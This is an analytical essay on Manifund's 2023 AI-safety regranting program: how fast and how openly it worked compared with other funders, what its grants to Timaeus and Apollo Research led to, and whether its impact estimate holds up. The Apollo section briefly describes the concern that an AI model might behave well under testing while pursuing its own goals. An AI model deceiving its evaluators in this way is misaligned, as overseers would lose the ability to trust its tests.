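Lightspeed solved this problem more thoroughly. Its evaluators each entered how much they would give to every project, and software refunded any overlap. If four evaluators each gave the same organization $1,000, the organization received $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend elsewhere. The software repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Evaluators therefore had much less to gain by hiding their enthusiasm and hoping that someone else would pay. But the method requires all the evaluators to enter their numbers in the same round, so most applicants have to wait for the round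 to end. Manifund's regrantors could act faster because they could pay on any day of the year, but they had to work out among themselves how to avoid waiting for one another to pay.

### How the other funders worked

Manifund said it would be faster and more open than other funders, spread decisions among more people, treat grantees better and train new grantmakers. The table compares Manifund with other funders in 2023 on the points that are easiest to check.

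| Funder | Who decided | Time | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | One regrantor, then a staff check | Under two weeks from first conversation (promised) | Names, amount, description and reasons |
| LTFF | Usually one part-time manager and the chair | Median of 29 days to a response | Most grants, with detailed reasons for some |
| SFF | Six recommenders, then the funders | About four months from the deadline (planned) | Organization, amount and purpose |
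| Open Philanthropy | An investigator, then senior staff | Typically 1–3 months to investigate, 1–2 weeks to approve and a month to finalize | Almost all grants, usually without individuals' names |
| Lightspeed Grants | About five evaluators, with the funders | 30–60 days, or 14 on request (promised) | Names and amounts |

LTFF was less of a committee than Manifund implied when it argued for regranting. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) wrote that the managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week and that by default only one of them looked at an application before she, as chair, gave it a second look. This resembled a regrantor's decision followed by a staff check, and Bergal mentioned turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors as one possible reform. Hubinger and Gleave were both former LTFF managers.

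A former manager who replied to Bergal wanted the opposite, full-time managers even if they had less expertise. They had become skeptical, especially after FTX, of part-time experts moving money mostly within their own social circles with little supervision. The criticism applies at least as strongly to Manifund, whose regrantors had other full-time jobs and even less supervision.

SFF did not require its six recommenders to agree either. They entered how much they valued each application, and software divided the money, favoring projects that at least one of them was excited about. The funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, could then adjust the amounts. Open Philanthropy was the most centralized of the five, because an investigator had to persuade senior leadership. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now gives certain senior staff small pools of money they can use without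 the standard approval.

Manifund's promised turnaround compares most favorably with Open Philanthropy's. In 2023, the last stage of an Open Philanthropy grant to an individual, from the start of formal approval to payment, took a median of 23 days, longer than Manifund's whole process was supposed to take. Open Philanthropy could finish a small or urgent investigation in a week or less, but its capacity-building team usually aimed to decide within eight weeks and generally could not pay in under five business days.

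Other funders besides Manifund also offered quick money in 2023. SFF's full round was slow, with applications due on 30 January and payment by the end of May, but organizations that applied a week early could ask for a "speculation grant" of up to $200,000 from each grantor who approved it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, the money could arrive within a week of the request. Lightspeed borrowed this system for its 14-day option. Its organizer later wrote, in the discussion *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, that Lightspeed had generally kept to its timelines or missed them only slightly.

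Manifund also had an easier job than LTFF, which received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and had to answer them all. Manifund's regrantors could ignore a proposal on the site. LTFF's mean response time was 54 days, well above the median, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Manifund did not publish a median response time, and a fair one would have to count the people who never heard back. But the process could be very fast for someone a regrantor already wanted to fund, as it was for Perez.

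Manifund's lead was clearer in openness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) gives no reasons for its largest entry, $3,247,000 for general support of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. Three of the six recommenders chose to remain anonymous. Lightspeed's $9.62 million appears in a later list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which still gives the purpose of many grants as "TBD". That list includes $88,900 for Elmore's work and $72,000 for Lantern, both of which Manifund also funded.

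Open Philanthropy stopped writing in depth about most grants in 2016, according to a note on its page *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. In 2023, it also began leaving out the names of most individuals and removed some from old pages, according to its page *Our process for publishing grant pages*. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports at LTFF because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped they would write reports anyway, but in hindsight thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. Manifund avoided this by making the write-up part of the grant, even though Chen suspected that write-ups were slowing regrantors down.

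Manifund judged that it had been much faster than other funders but had given grantees only slightly better feedback. Regrantors and recipients usually had little contact after a grant went out, while Open Philanthropy's investigators commonly checked in every six months.

LTFF had trouble hiring managers who understood technical AI safety, so training new grantmakers addressed a shortage. Bergal was unsure that people doing good research should spend any time on grants. Manifund asked for less of their time and gave them less money to manage.

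By 2025 Manifund was recommending regranting more narrowly, for urgent needs such as computing, travel or hiring an exceptional person quickly. It thought Open Philanthropy and SFF, which were slower but had far more money, were better suited to funding an organization's yearly plans.

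## Where the money went and what came of it

Regrantors committed about $70,000 in the first week. By the fourth week Manifund counted more than $600,000 in new commitments to 12 projects, half of it in a single grant to the evaluation group Apollo Research. In early September Manifund told Open Philanthropy that it had committed about $800,000. So most of the year's money went out in the last four months, much of it in the December rush.

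Manifund reported sending $2.06 million to 88 projects across all its programs in 2023. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million of this, and the rest was $95,000 in donations from the public and $45,000 for 34 impact certificates. Technical AI safety, meaning research on AI systems themselves rather than on laws and policy, got $1.57 million across 27 projects. AI governance got $112,000 across 10 projects and biosecurity got $97,000 across four, though Manifund filed some projects under more than one heading.

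Four projects received just over half of the grant money, so any judgment of the round depends heavily on them. They were Perez's research ($400,000), Apollo (at least $310,000), MATS ($190,000) and a new group called Timaeus ($143,200).

### Large and small regrantors

The large regrantors started 5 grants and the small ones started 11, an average of one per person in both groups. That is a poor showing for the large regrantors, who had three and a half times as much money in total. They started one grant for every $280,000 in their pool, while the small regrantors started one for every $36,000 in theirs.

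Manifund gave the large regrantors 7 out of 10 and the small ones 8. It explained that D had chosen people with excellent judgment who were too busy to look for projects or talk much with the other regrantors. The exception was Hubinger, who made nine of the group's grants, out of at most 20. The scores are Manifund's own, but they weren't all generous. It gave 2 out of 10 to an attempt to sell impact certificates in an essay contest.

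D reviewed the grants in September and, by Manifund's account, found them somewhat better than expected. The review covered less than half of the spending and none of the December rush, and D was judging people D had picked. Chen later wrote in *What happened to impact markets* (2026) that Aschenbrenner had suggested the program to Manifund and put Manifund in touch with a donor, evidently D. Aschenbrenner then got one of the five large budgets.

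Manifund's test of grant quality was lenient. Manifund wrote that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge had judged it, it funded a project that would otherwise have waited for money or gone without, or it was an obviously good grant of the kind LTFF makes. A grant that meets only the last condition gives no reason to have regrantors, since LTFF could have made it.

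There was little outside assessment to compare this with. Sempere (2023), in *Quick thoughts on Manifund’s application to Open Philanthropy*, praised the technical skill of the people behind Manifund and thought EA Funds compared badly. But he was a regrantor himself and warned that this might bias his thinking.

### Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland posted a proposal through the open call in the summer of 2023. His team wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network works internally, often after training. Hoogland's team wanted to study how a network's internal structure forms during training. They suspected that much of it appears in sudden changes, called phase transitions, and that singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, could help find and explain them. They planned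 to start with small models that researchers already partly understood.

Weinberg was excited about the proposal and wanted other regrantors to contribute. She considered a contract with a bonus for early backers, then settled on a simpler offer to add 10% to what others gave. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew the work of others on the team, responded with $100,000. By the fourth week the total was $112,000, and further contributions, including some from Kidd and Abramovitch, brought it to $143,200.

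Jesse Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, reviewed this grant and five others in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025). He counted backing from several regrantors in a grant's favor, because it means several experts judged the grant worth funding. Manifund has since written that Weinberg and Kidd contributed on the basis of Hubinger's funding and endorsement, so the four contributions to this grant were not all independent judgments and are weaker evidence than they look.

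This was the team's first research funding. They launched Timaeus as an organization in October 2023, and SFF gave it about $455,000 later that fall. Hoogland told Manifund that the regrants let the team start months earlier. Other funders could also see who had backed the work and why, and he was "pretty sure" this had helped with SFF. Richardson, however, thought the team would probably have got the later money anyway. The team had already applied to SFF and Lightspeed when they posted the proposal.

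The research went well by the standard the team had set. Timaeus published many papers with collaborators and gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Richardson concluded that phase transitions exist and matter, and that the approach was worth pursuing, though he described his review as "low-confidence, hot takes". In *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, Timaeus reported that a later grant had also produced papers, but that it had dropped one of the planned projects. Nobody has yet shown that the approach makes advanced AI safer, but the $143,200 was meant to fund only an initial investigation.

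### Apollo Research

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 to test AI models for deception. Its main worry was that a model might behave well under testing while pursuing its own goals. In *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo asked for about $600,000 to pay three more people for a year.

Chen expected regrantors to fund Apollo and played devil's advocate. He suspected it had already raised a lot and would soon raise more, and he thought regrantors might do better as the first funders of small projects. He asked how much money Apollo had. After checking with its funders, Apollo answered that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.5 million, SFF about $500,000 and others less than $200,000. That would pay for the existing team for about a year, but not for the new hires. Apollo added that several funders had held back because each expected another to fill the gap.

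Hubinger and Hume agreed to give Apollo $300,000 between them. Hume gave $200,000 and Hubinger $100,000, because Hume was keener on Apollo relative to his other options. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored one of Apollo's founders. He worried that Apollo might be growing too fast and that a small outside group might struggle to get access to the most advanced models. Abramovitch, the third regrantor, could not see why SFF and Open Philanthropy didn't fund all of it. He predicted that in two years Apollo would look better per dollar than most grants.

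The first payment was $310,249. Manifund's payment log shows three smaller ones later, and Manifund now puts the regrantors' total at $335,000.

Apollo has since grown to about 40 people. Manifund credits it with the first empirical tests for AI scheming. It has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so Hubinger's worry about access was mostly unfounded. It is hard to say how much the regrants contributed. Open Philanthropy made a further grant of $2,178,700, described in *Apollo Research general support*, and Manifund calls its own grant less exciting than some others because it came after $2 million from larger funders. The regrants probably let Apollo hire some people sooner, but nobody followed this up closely. When Apollo closed the project on Manifund's site, it explained that it had forgotten about it for a long time.

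### The smaller successes

The results of some of the smallest grants are easier to credit to a regrantor. Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had ideas for experiments and contacts at AI companies but was unsure whether to ask them for a desk and access to models. Becker's $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of Long's time, which he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. In his final report to Manifund, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and studied the possible welfare of Claude Opus 4 at its developer's request.

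ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, ran part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year. Becker thought philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. He and Hubinger gave about $38,000 over a year, which was ChinaTalk's first outside funding, according to Manifund. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media did. Chen gave Neuronpedia, then a game about AI safety, its first grant, of $2,500. Its developer turned it into a set of interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use.

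Hendrycks received a much larger grant, $190,000, which paid consultants to help write about 3,600 test questions on hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons and attack computer systems. The resulting WMDP benchmark became the standard test for researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models.

### Becker's account

Becker wrote the fullest account by any regrantor, though he mistakenly dates his regranting to the second half of 2022 instead of 2023. He was the first donor to nearly all of his eight projects. Most of them later raised significant money elsewhere, which he took as some evidence of sound judgment.

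Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage. But only one grant, $10,000 to an organization run by Greg Sadler, came from asking that network for recommendations, and only Long's came from something he would have known anyway. He guessed that good leads come from talking to people in person, and 2023 had been an isolated year for him. The people he asked also weren't in the habit of looking out for projects. This is a problem for Manifund's theory that regrantors know about projects other funders miss, although three people asked for money only because Becker persuaded them to.

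Publishing the grants made him more careful than he had been with his own donations, an effect Manifund had not emphasized. He didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers, and he felt responsible for whether projects happened. He planned to replace his recurring gifts with fewer, better-considered ones. This kind of accountability works before anyone posts a criticism, so the shortage of public criticism on the site is weak evidence of whether it worked.

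Becker expected other regrantors to use up their best leads quickly too, so he was a bit worried about how the model would scale. Manifund answered that it could add more regrantors.

He also complained that more than 30% of Manifund's funding had gone to MATS, Apollo and LTFF, none of which he thought needed regrantors. One commenter replied that the LTFF donations were a response to a matching offer involving Open Philanthropy. The commenter considered the offer misguided because it pulled money away from other projects. This explains only the LTFF donations, and Chen had raised much the same objection to Apollo before the grant was made.

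### Grants that fit badly

By 2025 Manifund had come to agree with much of this complaint. Richardson's review names three grants as poor fits for regranting:

- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch for a new AI benchmark. The details were confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that companies could use the benchmark to train more capable models.
- Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could simply give to the center.
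- Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management. Richardson feared that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave stood by the grant, because SaferAI was one of very few such groups with any influence in the EU and could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

All three grants seem to have come from budgets after 2023, but D had nominated all three regrantors for the original round. Chen added that the grants were not necessarily bad. Each was for $100,000 or more, went to an established recipient with plenty of money, and came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. Hume's $150,000 grant to MATS in 2023 also fits that description, except that Hubinger contributed a smaller amount.

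Hendrycks disputed his place on the list. The platform had been public for only two weeks, and he suggested that Manifund look instead at his WMDP grant, which was similar but had had time to produce results. A year later Manifund ranked WMDP among its best grants, which supports Chen's description of the pattern as a rough guide.

Manifund had already changed the design for its 2025 round. It dropped the split between large and small regrantors, gave each regrantor $100,000 or more, and encouraged them to make quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to people they knew. It told them that organizations that had raised over $1 million were usually better left to bigger funders, and cited Hubinger's support for MATS as an example of a less exciting grant. The money spread out somewhat. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows $2.0 million in grants for the 2025 round, of which the four largest projects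 got 38%. But the largest, the research group Forethought, still got $365,000.

In 2026 Manifund also began inviting people with at least $50,000 of their own to become self-funded regrantors. They choose the projects and Manifund handles the paperwork. Regranting was originally meant for donors who don't know the field, a reason that no longer applies when the regrantors are the donors.

### Did Timaeus pay for everything?

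In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organization that then won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates that the 2023 regrants would be worth $7.6 million if Timaeus had been a startup. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had put into regranting in total, and its 2026 fundraising appeal repeats the claim.

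Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. That is about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised from all sources in 2023, so the regrantors' $143,200 would account for about $7.6 million. Manifund says it assumes that all the donations in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year.

The result changes a lot with the inputs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs.

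| Grant counted | Credit to Timaeus | Return | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million (Manifund's version) | 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| $108 million | 20% | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| $160 million | 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| $108 million | 10% | 18-fold | $2.6 million |

Manifund regards 20% as conservative, and judging by the founding team it is, since four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes Resolution as a new organization "led by Geoffrey Irving", who came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus. Perhaps Irving could have raised most of the money without Timaeus. This possibility alone doesn't defeat the argument, because even the figure in the bottom row of the table is more than the $1.8 million available to the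 2023 regrantors.

The assumption about equity is weaker. The calculation holds if Timaeus sold the same number of shares each year, but startups more often sell a percentage of the company in each round, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold 20% a year, three more rounds would have cut the $7.6 million to about $3.9 million.

A bigger problem is that raising money isn't the same as having impact. An investor who sells shares in a startup gets cash, whereas Resolution's grant is a budget for work it hasn't done yet. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and it says that all of its research bets could fail. The amount also reflects growth in the field's funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. If Timaeus's share had only kept pace with that growth,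 it wouldn't be much of an achievement. Dividing the $7.6 million by six leaves about $1.3 million, less than the 2023 regrantors had available to give. That adjustment is crude, and Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to grow. That argument supports early funding in general, but a larger budget in 2026 still doesn't measure what Timaeus achieved.

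The calculation also ignores that the regrantors gave first, which is the main thing Manifund wants credit for. It treats all of 2023 as one round, so SFF's $455,000 earned the same 53-fold return, or about $24 million, even though SFF paid months later through a slower process. The regrantors' $7.6 million is their 24% share of that year's donations applied to the $32 million. For the regrants to have made that much difference, there would have to have been roughly a 24% chance that Timaeus would never have reached this point without them. Hoogland's account of how the grant helped with SFF makes some chance of that plausible. Richardson's view that the later money would probably have come anyway suggests that the regrants mainly sped Timaeus up by a few months.

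Manifund's choice of Timaeus as an example is also a problem. Its regrantors have backed 201 projects, and the one that looks best afterwards is likely to be one whose value the chosen measure exaggerates. Manifund also picked the measure after the $160 million arrived. It argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a program's worth. This works if the value of the hit is certain, since one return of $7.6 million would cover $5.2 million in costs even if every other grant achieved nothing. Manifund identified its other top hits by asking the AI model Claude to rank Manifund's own grants, with no comparison to other funders. A fairer test would apply one measure to every 2023 regrant and to the grants that LTFF and SFF made in the same year.
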